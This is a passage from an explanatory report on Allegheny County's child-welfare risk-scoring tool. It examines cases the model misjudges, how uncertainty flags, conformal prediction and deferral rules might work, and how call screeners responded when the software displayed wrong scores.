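| A rare combination of fields | A truant aged 17½ with a long agency history | Yes, if they include enough similar teenagers |
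| A new event | A recall empties the shelves | No, because it had not happened yet |
| A thin or missing record | A family moved to the county last month | Only if they include that family's own history |

Ho and Burke report that social workers once came to the apartment of Charity Chandler-Cole, a member of the Los Angeles County Commission for Children and Families, because someone had reported that a grand piano had been thrown at her nephew. She didn't own a piano. A database can record the date of such a report and the finding that it was unfounded, but it probably has no field to show that the allegation was absurd from the start. A model that counts earlier reports could give this one the same weight as a credible allegation that an investigator couldn't prove.

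Some cases have a rare combination of fields. Cherna gave Social Work Today the example of a 17½-year-old reported for truancy, who could score 20, the highest possible score, because of his long history in the system. Yet he was nearly an adult and, Cherna said, no longer had to attend school. A manager could override the score.

Every fact needed to recognise the problem was already in the data. The difficulty is that a weighted sum adds up each field separately. Unless the developers create a field for the combination, a long history raises the total by the same amount for a 17-year-old as for a toddler. A lower weight for older children would offset some of this, but that weight has to suit all teenagers, including those with no history. The target outcome also covers two years, and this boy would turn 18 after six months. (Cherna was speaking before the county had its first outside evaluation,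 so he was probably describing version 1, and the 20 may have come from its repeat-report model.)

Under the county's later rules, in place since at least October 2019, the high-risk protocol applies only when a child in the household is 16 or under, so a report about this boy alone would not default to an investigation. An agency can write a rule like that once it has noticed a recurring problem and can describe it with data fields it already has.

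It can be hard to predict whether a new event will raise or lower a family's risk. Julia Reuben, an administrator in Allegheny County's human services department, expected more maltreatment when parents lack money for food, because stress makes it more likely. NCCPR quotes her and reports that the county was preparing for more referrals. If Reuben is right, losing income or benefits makes some families more dangerous than their records suggest. The same loss leaves other children hungry even though their parents are doing everything they can, and those families are less dangerous than a report of a hungry child would normally suggest. A model fitted to earlier years cannot separate the two groups, and a single correction to every score would be wrong for both.

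Because the AFST enters zeros for missing data, its score will often be too low for a family that has just moved to the county. Infants also have short records. A seven-month-old has at most seven months of her own, and nearly everything else in her file describes other people. The markers for missing data help only if families with missing records have similar risks, but a family that moved for a new job and one that moved to avoid an investigation may have very different risks.

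One case can belong to several of these groups. The Hackneys' account includes a fact that no data field records and a child with little recorded history. Anyone scoring a similar family in May 2022 would also have faced a new event, the formula shortage.

### Identical records get identical scores

A model's score depends only on the fields it receives, so two families with the same values in every field get the same score, however different their situations are.

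A 2021 Philadelphia case contrasts with the Hackneys'. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2023) describes an infant, C.W., whom a hospital treated for severe malnutrition. She was "an eager feeder" who wanted more, and she gained 400 grams in the hospital on six ounces of formula per feeding. Her doctor concluded that she had simply received too few calories. The city took her into protective custody after a general protective services (GPS) report.

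In both cases, a malnourished baby was hospitalized, reported to child welfare and removed from the family. In the hospital, one baby took all the formula she was given, while the other refused it and needed a feeding tube. None of the five kinds of record that version 2 of the AFST used would have shown that difference.

An invented example shows what happens when an unrecorded circumstance suddenly becomes common. Take all reports about underfed babies whose families have one particular set of records, x. Assume for now that the agency removes a child only when the home is dangerous, so that the risk of removal and the risk of danger are the same. The risk is normally 30 percent, but if the parents couldn't find formula and this explains the baby's condition, it is 5 percent. Let q be the share of these reports that scarcity explains. The average risk is then

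P(removal | x) = q × 0.05 + (1 − q) × 0.30

In the development data, formula was almost always available and q was 0.1 percent. The average risk was 29.98 percent, so a well-fitted model gives these babies a risk of about 30 percent. During a shortage, q rises to 40 percent and the average risk falls to 20 percent. The model still gives about 30 percent because x has not changed.

For every 1,000 such reports, the model now predicts 300 removals when only 200 should occur. The whole error comes from the 400 families who couldn't find formula, for whom the model predicts 120 removals instead of 20. Its prediction of 180 removals among the other 600 families is correct.

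Lowering all of these predictions to 20 percent would correct the total but not the individual scores. Families who couldn't find formula would still have a predicted risk four times too high, and the prediction for the remaining families would be too low. Separating the two groups requires information about the shortage.

Adding a field for scarce formula before the shortage would have achieved little. Version 2 had 32,224 training records. If 0.1 percent of them had involved scarce formula, the developers would have had about 32 records to estimate the field's weight from. The estimate would have been very uncertain, and the LASSO penalty could have reduced the weight to zero.

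### Why the AUC hardly changes

The usual accuracy test would not expose the problem even if the test data contained some of these families. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers test a model on 10,000 children. The agency later removed 1,000 of them from home (the positives) and left 9,000 at home (the negatives). The AUC compares every positive with every negative, for a total of 9 million pairs. If the model ranks 6.84 million of those pairs correctly, its AUC is 0.760.

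Now suppose that 30 of the negatives are babies whose parents couldn't find formula. Had the model ranked them as well as it ranked the average negative, they would have contributed 30 × 1,000 × 0.76 = 22,800 correct pairs. Suppose that it instead makes the worst possible error and ranks all 30 above every child who was in fact removed. None of their pairs is then correct, and the AUC becomes

(6,840,000 − 22,800) / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.757

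A test of this size has a 95 percent margin of error of nearly 0.02, so a change of 0.003 would look like chance. The AUC would fall to 0.74 only if the model ranked about 240 of these babies above every positive case. If the shortage began after the developers had collected their data, the test would include none of these babies and the AUC would stay at 0.760.

The error would be obvious to anyone who could pick out the 30 babies. If the model had given each of them a 60 percent chance of removal, it would have predicted 18 removals in a group that had none. But picking them out requires a data field showing that formula was scarce, and if the developers had such a field, they could have given it to the model. Analysts can check accuracy separately only for groups they can identify in the data, such as infants or Black children.

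### A wrong removal counts as a correct prediction

These examples assume that the agency always reaches the right conclusion, so that a safe child stays at home and the data show the tool's mistake. When the agency reaches the wrong conclusion, some of the worst mistakes do not appear in the data.

Suppose a baby who is safe at home gets a score of 19. If the investigator learns about the formula and closes the case, the baby is recorded as a false positive. If the investigator misreads the situation and a judge orders removal, the target outcome has occurred, so the same score counts as a correct prediction. The tool's measured accuracy is therefore higher when the baby is wrongly removed than when the investigator correctly closes the case.

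In the version 2 test, 47.6 percent of flagged reports ended in a removal, or 476 out of every 1,000. Suppose that 40 of those 476 removals were mistakes. If investigators had recognised them and left the children at home, the share of flags counted as correct would have fallen to 43.6 percent, even though the agency would have treated 40 families better.

A mistaken removal stays in the data even if it is later corrected, because the outcome being predicted is whether a child was removed within two years. A child who goes home after three months still counts as removed, as would a child whose parents later persuaded a court that the agency had violated their rights.

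The Hackneys' daughter entered foster care eight days after the report to the county. If her score was high, her case counts as a success for the tool. If it was low, her case counts as a removal the tool failed to predict, and it will raise the weights for families with similar records when the county next refits the model. Neither classification allows for the possibility that the removal was wrong.

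Sarah Morris, a Denver attorney who works with Colorado's office for parents' lawyers, described this circularity to ABA Journal as the system "processing its own process". Her description fits how the data are scored, but it isn't evidence of how many removals are mistaken. If nearly all are justified, the distortion is small overall, though it could still be large among families whose circumstances investigators often misread.

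### Is context the call screener's job?

Defenders of the AFST can reply that the score is designed to summarise the records, and that the screener supplies whatever the records leave out, such as a formula shortage. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, told ABA Journal that the score is "one piece of many" that staff consider and that the tool is "advisory only".

This division of labour works well for Cherna's truant, because his age is on the form and a manager who sees it beside the score can tell that something is wrong. It also lets an agency respond quickly to events. A supervisor who hears about a recall on the morning news can tell screeners to ask every caller about formula that afternoon, whereas the agency would have to wait at least two years for new outcomes before refitting the model.

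But the screener has to find out about the unusual fact first. The passage Ward quotes from the ChildLine report describes disabilities and too few feeds. It doesn't mention the shortage, the change of brand, or the baby's refusal to take her bottles. A screener with only that passage would have had to think to ask about these things and call someone who knew the answer.

The screener would then have to work out how much to discount the score. In the invented example, the right adjustment is from 30 percent to 5 percent, but a screener sees only a rank, or no number at all under the high-risk protocol. Staff could also count the same fact twice. The type of allegation is already one of the model's inputs, so a screener worried about an underfed baby may take a high score as independent confirmation when part of it comes from the allegation.

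Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to examine how they talk about scores. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they attributed the difference to the score's emphasis on past records and lack of contextual knowledge, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match it. So they were aware of the weakness that the defenders expect them to compensate for. But a worker could give the same explanation for ignoring a correct score, and a general willingness to disagree does not show that workers can recognise when a score is wrong.

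### People also misjudge rare cases

Another reply is that staff would also make mistakes about these families without the score. *Draft Ethical Report Concerning* (2020), one of three reviews of the ethics of Allegheny's tool, warns that frontline staff have biases and rely on mental shortcuts, and cautions against romanticising either human or statistical judgment.

The Hackneys' allegations support this reply. According to the lawsuit, the caseworker wrote in her notes that the baby was eating two or three times a day. The family says four adults took turns feeding her, six to nine times a day in total. Andrew Hackney told Ho and Burke that when a social worker asked how often he fed the baby, he took the question literally and counted only his own two feeds. The parents also allege that a nurse told the caseworker she wouldn't send the baby home with them because "they all seem to have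 disabilities". If these allegations are true, people made the decisive errors while face to face with a family who could have answered more questions.

Human error doesn't excuse the tool's errors, though. A family that one screener misunderstands may get a fair hearing from another, while a model makes the same error for every family with the same records until someone changes it. This consistency helps if the agency discovers the problem, because one correction fixes every later score, but agencies are least likely to discover errors that affect unusual cases.

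A direct comparison would also need far more cases than a single county is likely to have. Suppose researchers identified 60 safe families affected by a shortage and assigned half to screeners with a score and half to screeners without one. If the screeners with a score wrongly investigated 18 of their 30 families and the others 12 of 30, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −5 to 45. Even a gap that large could be due to chance. The researchers would also need a way to establish, independently of the agency, that all 60 families were safe.

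## Scores without a measure of doubt: uncertainty flags and deferral

Call screeners could more easily allow for missing context if the software used an uncertainty flag to mark scores that are less reliable than usual. Under deferral, the software instead withholds the score when a stated rule applies and leaves the case to human judgment.

### What staff see on the screen

Public documents describe the displays of three hotline tools.

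| Tool | Display | When staff see no number |
|---|---|---|
| AFST version 1 (2016) | A score from 1 to 20 on a "thermometer", with a risk category | The county holds only demographic data on everyone in the report, or the software times out |
| AFST version 2 (2018) | A score from 1 to 20 on a bar running from green to red | As above, or a high-risk or low-risk protocol applies |
| Safety at Screening Tool, Oregon (2019) | Two scores from 1 to 4 for each child, and the highest of each for the report | The child is already in substitute care |
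| Douglas County Decision Aide, Colorado (2019) | A score from 1 to 20 | The report needs an immediate response |

None of these descriptions mentions an interval around the score or a warning that the score may be unreliable for a particular family. A summary of research by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reproduces three AFST screens, one with a number and one for each protocol, and describes no other kind. Staff may still see some measure of doubt that the public documentation leaves out.

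The AFST's "no score" rule is the closest of these to deferral. But the software would produce a score even if the only record the Data Warehouse held on a family was a grandmother's jail booking, and nothing in the published displays would show the screener how little information the score was based on.

Oregon DHS explains that its screeners had to confirm they had reviewed the scores before deciding. Douglas County delays the score instead. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) reports that a team of at least three staff discusses most reports the morning after the call and sees the score only after reaching a decision. The county chose this order after trying both for four weeks. One concern was that a team that saw a high score first would screen the family in without further thought. The delay protects the team's own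 judgment, but it doesn't help the team judge how reliable the score is.

Developers do calculate uncertainty when they test their tools. Vaithianathan and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.748 to 0.771 for the AUC of AFST version 2, and they plot intervals around the removal rate for each score. About 680 of the test records should have had a score of 20, and about 55 percent of those ended in removal, so the interval for that rate runs from roughly 51 to 59 percent. That is fairly precise for the group, but a screener can't use it to judge whether a particular family resembles the rest of the group.

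Allegheny County's staff training for version 1 emphasised confirmation bias, stigmatisation and "high confidence in the accuracy of scores", according to a methodology report from the county's Department of Human Services. The wording does not make clear whether trainers encouraged such confidence or warned against it.

Screeners would also have to notice a flag among everything else on the display, and the evidence on whether they find the existing display helpful is contradictory. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) reports that 70 percent of screeners with an opinion found the thermometer of little or no help. According to the county's FAQ, 44 percent of all screeners found it helpful or somewhat helpful and 19 percent found it of little or no help, which would mean that about 70 percent of those with an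 opinion found it at least somewhat helpful. One of the two documents has probably reversed the groups.

### Why 50 percent does not mean "unknown"

Suppose a model gives two children the same 50 percent risk of removal. The first child's records resemble those of 2,000 earlier children, 1,000 of whom the agency removed. The second child's records resemble those of only four, two of whom it removed. The AFST would show the same rank for both children, even though the 95 percent confidence interval is about 48 to 52 percent for the first and 7 to 93 percent for the second.

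Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about the case. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y | x), the variance of the outcome among cases with the same recorded values x, and classifies all other uncertainty in a prediction as epistemic.

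For a yes-or-no outcome, the arithmetic is short. Let p be a child's true risk, which nobody knows exactly, and let m be the average of the values it could plausibly take. Then

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term on the right measures chance and the second measures ignorance. If p is known to be 0.5, the total is 0.25 and all of it is chance. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, m and the total are unchanged, but 0.09 of the total is chance and 0.16 is ignorance. A predicted probability gives only m, so it can't distinguish the two situations.

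A well-supported prediction of 50 percent is also a high risk at a hotline. In the version 2 data, about 18 percent of the investigated children were later removed, so 50 percent is nearly three times the average. If the records contained no useful information about a child, a sensible prediction would be the average, 18 percent. The AFST may predict an even lower risk, because it enters zeros for missing data.

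Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on what someone has recorded. In an example from Gruber and colleagues, a die roll is pure chance to anyone who has no measurements, but someone who measured the die's starting position and every movement could predict the result. Similarly, if no field records whether parents could find infant formula, the difference between a shortage and neglect counts as chance, no matter how many records the county collects. A phone call might still settle the matter, so a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty (the part due to ignorance) doesn't mean that staff have nothing left to find out.

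### Detecting unusual records

The most direct way to find an edge case is to measure how far its records are from those in the training data. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A simple version has four steps:

1. Put the fields on a common scale, such as the number of standard deviations from the average.
2. Choose a measure of distance that allows for fields that usually rise and fall together.
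3. Calculate the distance for a set of ordinary past cases, and choose a cut-off that only 1 percent of them exceed.
4. Calculate the distance for each new case, and show a flag if it exceeds the cut-off.

With two fields, a and b, whose correlation is r, one common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose a child's age and number of earlier reports have a correlation of 0.6, because older children have had more time to collect reports. A teenager who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 2.8. An infant who is 1.5 below average in age and 1.5 above in reports has a D² of 11.3, because that combination is rare even though neither value is extreme. If the data followed bell curves, about 1 percent of cases would exceed 9.2, so a threshold set there would flag the infant but not the teenager.

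Choosing a distance measure is harder with hundreds of fields. A family can be unusual in ways that have no bearing on risk, and flagging it would waste the screener's time. Failing to flag a family that is unusual in ways that do affect risk is a more serious error. This can happen when missing records make a family look like the many families with a clean history. A detector could tell them apart only where the AFST has a separate marker for missing data.

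A detector of this kind could have flagged a family affected by the formula shortage only if the records reflected the shortage in some way. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the same point about hiring, where an applicant can closely resemble earlier employees on every recorded feature but differ in unrecorded circumstances.

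Agencies have put more effort into detecting changes in the data as a whole. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services admits in its FAQ that the original design should have included automatic detection of unusual incoming data, and says that in 2019 staff were building a tool to alert analysts when a variable changed significantly. The Douglas County methodology lists changepoint detection as part of its deployment. This method looks for the date when a series of numbers shifted. Such alerts can reveal a broken data feed, but they go to the people who maintain the model and don't mark individual scores.

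### When equally accurate models disagree

Disagreement between models can also be a sign that little is known about a case. To check for it, an agency would fit several models to the same data and keep those with about the same accuracy, then score each new case with all of them and show a flag if the scores were far apart. The choice of model would hardly matter if three models gave a family 18, 19 and 20. With scores of 18, 9 and 13, the high-risk protocol would apply only if the county had installed the first model.

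The AFST's developers already had the models for such a test, since LASSO, the random forest and XGBoost were about equally accurate for version 2. Vaithianathan and colleagues note that the models gave scores above 17 to different families, but don't report how many. At the high-risk threshold, LASSO flagged 53.7 percent of the reports that ended in removal and the random forest flagged 56.6 percent. The two models could have disagreed about anywhere from 3 to 90 percent of these reports, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

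In an earlier comparison of version 1 with a random forest, both models flagged 54 percent of the child records that ended in removal, the forest alone flagged 24 percent, version 1 alone flagged 5 percent, and neither flagged 17 percent. The models therefore disagreed on 29 percent of these records. But they weren't equally accurate on that test, and having siblings in both the training and test data had inflated the forest's results. That mistake probably explains some of the disagreement.

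A less demanding method needs only one kind of model. The developers refit it to perhaps 200 random resamples of the training records and calculate the new family's score each time. The spread of those scores shows how much the result depends on which families happened to be in the training data, but it can't reveal a flaw that every refitted model shares.

Agreement between models is weak reassurance for the same reason. If past investigators often misjudged parents with intellectual disabilities, models trained on the resulting removals could agree closely because they all repeat the error. Mukundan and colleagues warn that several measures may agree because they share the same institutional bias.

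### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to decide which outcomes remain plausible for a new case. It works with any model, and it comes with a guarantee about how often the true outcome will be among those it keeps. For a removal model with a target of 90 percent, the procedure is:

1. Set aside 999 past cases that played no part in fitting the model. These are the calibration cases.
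2. Give each one an error score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model predicted a 30 percent risk of removal, the error is 0.70 if removal followed and 0.30 if it did not.
3. Sort the 999 errors and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new child, calculate the error that each possible outcome would produce, and keep every outcome whose error is no larger than the threshold.

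The number 900 is the target, 0.90, multiplied by 1,000, which counts the 999 calibration cases plus the new case. If the product isn't a whole number, it is rounded up. If the new case is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 900 smallest.

Suppose the threshold turns out to be 0.70. Three children would get these results:

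| Predicted risk | Error if removal follows | Error if it does not | Outcomes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | No removal |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Both |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | Removal |

A screen could show "both" as an uncertainty flag. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring*, express the same comparison as a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration errors at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

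Here n is the number of calibration cases. Dropping every outcome with a p-value of 0.10 or less gives the same result as applying the threshold.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so a method can meet it while performing poorly on the children who matter most. Suppose 180 of 1,000 children are later removed, and the method keeps the true outcome for all 820 of the others but for only 80 of the 180. It is right for 900 children, which meets the 90 percent target, but it has excluded the true outcome for 100 of the 180 removed children.

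An agency can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each outcome, or for each group it wants to protect. Each threshold needs its own calibration cases. With a 90 percent target and only eight cases for a group, the formula calls for the ninth-ranked case, which doesn't exist, so the method has to keep both outcomes for every child in that group. That is appropriate for a very rare kind of case, but the agency first needs a field in its data that identifies the group.

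The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could have arrived in any order. A shortage or a change in the law breaks this assumption. Even without such changes, the calibration cases for a two-year outcome are at least two years old. Sesia and Svetnik's version can use patients with incomplete follow-up by giving more weight to similar patients whose outcomes are known. A hotline might adapt this method to learn from more recent reports, but the method would not supply the results of investigations that never took place.

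The method also doesn't produce a reliable "50 percent, plus or minus 5" for one family. Sesia and Svetnik explain that a valid confidence interval for one patient's true survival probability isn't feasible without further assumptions. They instead control errors among groups of flagged patients. For example, if their method selects patients as having at least an 80 percent chance of surviving three years, on average about 80 percent or more of those selected should survive that long. The equivalent for a child welfare agency would be a limit on the share of families in its low-risk protocol whose children are removed.

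### From Chow's reject rule to learning to defer

The methods described so far measure doubt, but an agency also has to decide how much doubt justifies withholding a score. The classic answer, from the computer scientist C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), is that a system should refuse to classify a case when the expected harm from a mistake exceeds the harm from refusing.

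If each mistake carries a penalty of 1 and each refusal a penalty of 0.4, the rule withholds predictions between 40 and 60 percent. That would be perverse at a hotline. The AFST's 55 percent removal rate for a score of 20 falls inside that range, so the rule would hide many of the highest scores and still show the low ones. It would treat a well-supported estimate of high risk as if the evidence were too weak to give one.

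Unequal costs change the result. Let a missed removal cost 5, a needless investigation 1 and a deferral 0.5. For a child with removal risk p, the expected costs are:

- 5p for screening out
- 1 − p for screening in
- 0.5 for deferring

Deferral has the lowest expected loss when the predicted risk, p, is between 10 and 50 percent, so a risk of 55 percent would now lead to an investigation. The agency has to set the losses, which requires a moral judgment about missed children and needless intrusion. Chow's rule also depends on p being correct. If a family's true risk is 5 percent but the model gives 60 percent, the rule would not defer the case.

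Refusing makes sense only if someone else can do better. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to take the accuracy of the human decision-maker into account. The training procedure minimises a loss of this form:

L = Σ [(1 − s) × ℓ(y, m) + s × (ℓ(y, h) + γ)]

The sum runs over past cases. In each one, y is what happened, m is the model's prediction, h is the human's decision, and ℓ is the penalty for being wrong. The switch s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is the penalty for using the human's time.

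Suppose the model is wrong about 30 percent of infants with short records and 30 percent of teenagers with long histories, while staff are wrong about 20 percent of the infants and 35 percent of the teenagers. With γ at 0.05, deferring to staff has an expected loss of 0.25 per case for the infants and 0.40 for the teenagers, compared with 0.30 for the model in both groups. The system therefore defers on the infants and uses the model for the teenagers.

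Child welfare records are poorly suited to this calculation. If y is removal, the formula penalises a screener for sending help to a family whose child then stays safely at home. If staff screened a family out, nobody knows what an investigation would have led to. The values of h come from decisions made under past workloads and policies, so they may not match the decisions staff would make on deferred cases.

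### Using agreement among staff

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues addressed part of this problem with child welfare data in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). They reasoned that a recorded outcome such as removal misses some of what experienced staff look for, so they proposed training a model on past staff decisions in the kinds of case where staff agree with one another, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere.

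Measuring agreement is difficult because usually only one worker decides each case. The researchers fitted a model to predict staff decisions, then estimated how strongly each worker's past decisions influenced the prediction for a given case. They treated staff as consistent on cases of that kind if many workers' decisions supported the same prediction, but not if the prediction depended mainly on one worker or if some workers' decisions raised it while others' lowered it. In simulations of a clinical setting and on real child welfare data, models trained on labels that combined outcomes with staff decisions predicted better than models trained on either alone.

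The study changes what a model learns from, and it didn't test an uncertainty flag on working screeners. Its measure of agreement could still help an agency decide when to defer to staff. If staff consistently agree about one kind of case and the score often differs from their decisions, the agency has reason to examine the score. But staff can agree because they share a prejudice. A model trained on their consistent decisions would then reproduce that prejudice, and a deferral rule based on agreement would send the affected families to the people least likely to notice it.

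### What a missing score does at a hotline

Much of the research on deferral assumes that the computer decides some cases and a person decides the rest. At the hotlines in Allegheny and Douglas counties, people decide every case, so deferral can only mean hiding the score or marking it as doubtful. The useful comparison is between the decisions staff make with the score and without it, and an agency could measure the difference by hiding scores for a random selection of reports.

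Allegheny's "no score" reports are the closest existing evidence of how staff treat a missing score. Under version 1, staff screened in 23 percent of them, compared with 31 percent of reports in the low band and 41 percent overall. Staff may have read a missing score as a sign of safety, but families with no records may also really be safer, and the figures can't separate these explanations. An agency that starts hiding scores should check that staff don't treat unknown risk as low risk.

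Withholding scores would also affect some groups more than others, depending on the rule. By the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children and 39 percent of White children had received scores of 15 to 20, so hiding scores near a 50 percent risk would probably hide a larger share of Black children's scores. A detector for thin records would more often affect families who had recently moved to the county. Version 2 ranked risk slightly more accurately among non-Black children (AUC 0.774) than among Black children (AUC 0.744), so conformal thresholds set separately for each group would probably return "both" more often for Black children.

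Withholding a score helps a safe family whose score is wrongly high, and it can help a child in danger whose score is wrongly low. It does harm when the score was right and the screener misses the danger without it. An agency would have to compare these effects within each group, because withholding scores at the same rate across groups could still produce unequal results.

A flag also produces false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scores are badly wrong, and a flag marks 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. It would mark 16 bad scores and 98 sound ones, so only 14 percent of its warnings would be right. Screeners who checked a few flagged families and found nothing unusual might soon ignore the flag.

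Allegheny could study this without changing its current screening. The county's methodology report for version 1 says that the software stores a history of every run, including more than 800 variables for each person. Analysts could add flags to those old runs and check whether the flagged scores were less accurate. They could check accuracy only against recorded outcomes, so a high score followed by a mistaken removal would still count as accurate.

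### Defaults that work in the opposite direction

Deferral makes it easier to set aside a doubtful score, but under Allegheny's high-risk protocol, a supervisor has to give written reasons for setting aside a high one. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the probability of a screen-in rose substantially for children under this protocol. The supervisor also can't see the score, and so can't tell an 18, which barely qualifies, from a 20.

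Using the highest score in the household adds to the problem, because each additional child is another chance for an error to determine the default. Suppose random error alone gives each of four children a 10 percent chance of scoring 18 or more. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one child would trigger the protocol would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. The true figure would be lower because siblings share most of their family records, but it would still be above 10 percent.

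Defaults have a reasonable purpose, since a score can't improve decisions if staff disregard it whenever it conflicts with their first impression. In 2019 the county was considering a stronger approach because its defaults had only slightly increased how often decisions matched the model. A compromise would be to keep the default for well-supported scores and remove it when a flag appears. The supervisor would then see the score and the reason for doubt, and could screen the report out without writing a justification. The low-risk protocol arguably needs the same exception, because a family with missing records can qualify for a default screen-out.

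### Suspending scores for a known event

A flag calculated from a family's records can't respond to a shortage that those records don't show, but a manager who knows about the shortage can. The county's FAQ acknowledges that the AFST can't anticipate external shocks, and recommends close communication with frontline managers or monitoring of the whole decision process. An agency could turn this into a standing rule:

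1. A named manager declares the event, using evidence from outside the hotline, such as a product recall.
2. The rule states which reports it covers, for example neglect reports about infants.
3. For those reports, the software adds a note with questions to ask, removes the default or hides the score.
4. The rule ends on a fixed date unless the manager renews it, and the software keeps a list of the affected reports for later study.

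Version 2 of the AFST has fields for infants and for neglect allegations, so the software could identify most of the relevant reports, but not which of those families had struggled to find formula. In the hypothetical shortage described earlier, scarcity explained 400 of 1,000 reports, and the predictions for the other 600 were sound. Hiding all 1,000 scores would discard those 600 sound predictions. Showing the scores with a note to ask about formula would keep them and prompt screeners to collect the information missing from the records.

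In Allegheny, such a note would have little effect on which infants get a visit, because the county visits all of them anyway. It could still prompt the investigator to ask about formula, if it stayed in the file and did not reveal the score. At the hotline, the rule would matter more for events that affect older children, such as a long school closure or a sudden loss of food benefits. A manager would need to know only that families' records might no longer predict danger as they had before, not whether the event had made families more or less dangerous than those records suggested.

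The rule depends on someone noticing the event and reporting it. In late 2017, Allegheny's hotline was short of staff and had more calls than usual, so screeners began sorting reports into piles by apparent seriousness before running the AFST. Some reports in the least serious pile were later found to have high-risk scores, in some cases after a week or two. Frontline managers had not reported the change, and the county writes that it was lucky to catch the problem. It has since begun actively monitoring how reports move through the process.

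A rule triggered by the February 2022 formula recall would also have started too late for the Hackneys, three months after the county removed their daughter. An earlier trigger, such as reports from paediatricians or food banks that parents can't find a product, would catch more of these families but would also cast doubt on many sound scores during shortages that never became serious.

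## Whether call screeners catch wrong scores, and what the tools changed

When the screen has no uncertainty flag, the staff who read a score have to notice if it is wrong. Agencies that use these tools cite this human judgment as a safeguard, but it can fail. People may follow a recommendation despite having information that contradicts it (automation bias), or disregard useful recommendations, often because they have seen the software make a mistake (algorithm aversion). The best evidence on how hotline staff behave comes from a software fault in Allegheny County.

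### When the AFST displayed the wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined screening decisions from the AFST's first 17 months, August 2016 to December 2017. In that period, some of the software's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a mother with four earlier reports could be counted as having none. The researchers later recalculated the inputs and compared the score shown to screeners with the score the corrected inputs produced. They worked with the county's human services department, and Chouldechova had earlier written a paper with the tool's developers.

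Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so. The analysis covers 11,802 reports and leaves out those with no score, those the law required the county to investigate, and those about families already under investigation. Version 1 labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's removal score was 18 or more, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to screen such a report out.

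| What the screen showed | Share that staff screened in |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all reports | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Staff therefore followed a wrong "mandatory" label less often than a right one. The 66 percent figure covers both right and wrong labels, so the rate for right labels must be higher. It would be 68 percent if a fifth of the labels were wrong and 75 percent if half were. Staff still sent an investigator in more than half of the cases where the label was wrong. Some of those families will have needed a visit because of what the caller said, since staff screened in about 45 percent of all the reports in the study.

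Staff did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they were about twice as likely to screen in the ones that should have had a higher score. Investigators then opened cases for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in the same band. Staff screened in reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label at about the same rate regardless of what was displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

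Staff corrected much less for scores that were too high. Below the top band, they screened in families with an inflated score, such as a false 14, about as often as families who had correctly received the same score. For parents in unusual but harmless circumstances, this kind of error matters most.

Screeners could have produced these results without noticing the fault. By listening to the caller and reading the family's records, they would often reach the decision that the correct score supported, whatever number was on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which suggests that they did not detect it. Staff still took some account of the tool. They screened in 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for the label before the tool was introduced and 71 percent of those that qualified afterwards,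 with no change in the overall screen-in rate.

The recalculated scores may also make screeners look better at catching errors than they were. Some inputs differed because the case had developed since the call, for example when a different adult turned out to be the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, it would look as if the tool had underestimated the risk and the screener had caught the error. The researchers expected these changes to affect scores less than the false zeros did.

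Screeners were well placed to catch errors because they could still read the correct records in the county's data system and had learned the job before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A follow-up on the same fault, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), also found more screen-ins when the displayed score was too low. Senior screeners screened in more reports than junior and temporary staff who saw the same scores and case characteristics. That result doesn't show which group was right, but it does mean that the human check depends on which screener takes the call.

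### What Allegheny's screeners said the tool could not know

Two 2022 studies from Carnegie Mellon University examined why such disagreements occur. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues combined interviews with an analysis of four years of screening decisions in Allegheny County. Staff disagreed with the tool in about a third of cases. The gap between the screen-in rates of Black and White children was 9 percentage points with staff making the decisions, and would have been 20 points if the county had followed the tool alone.

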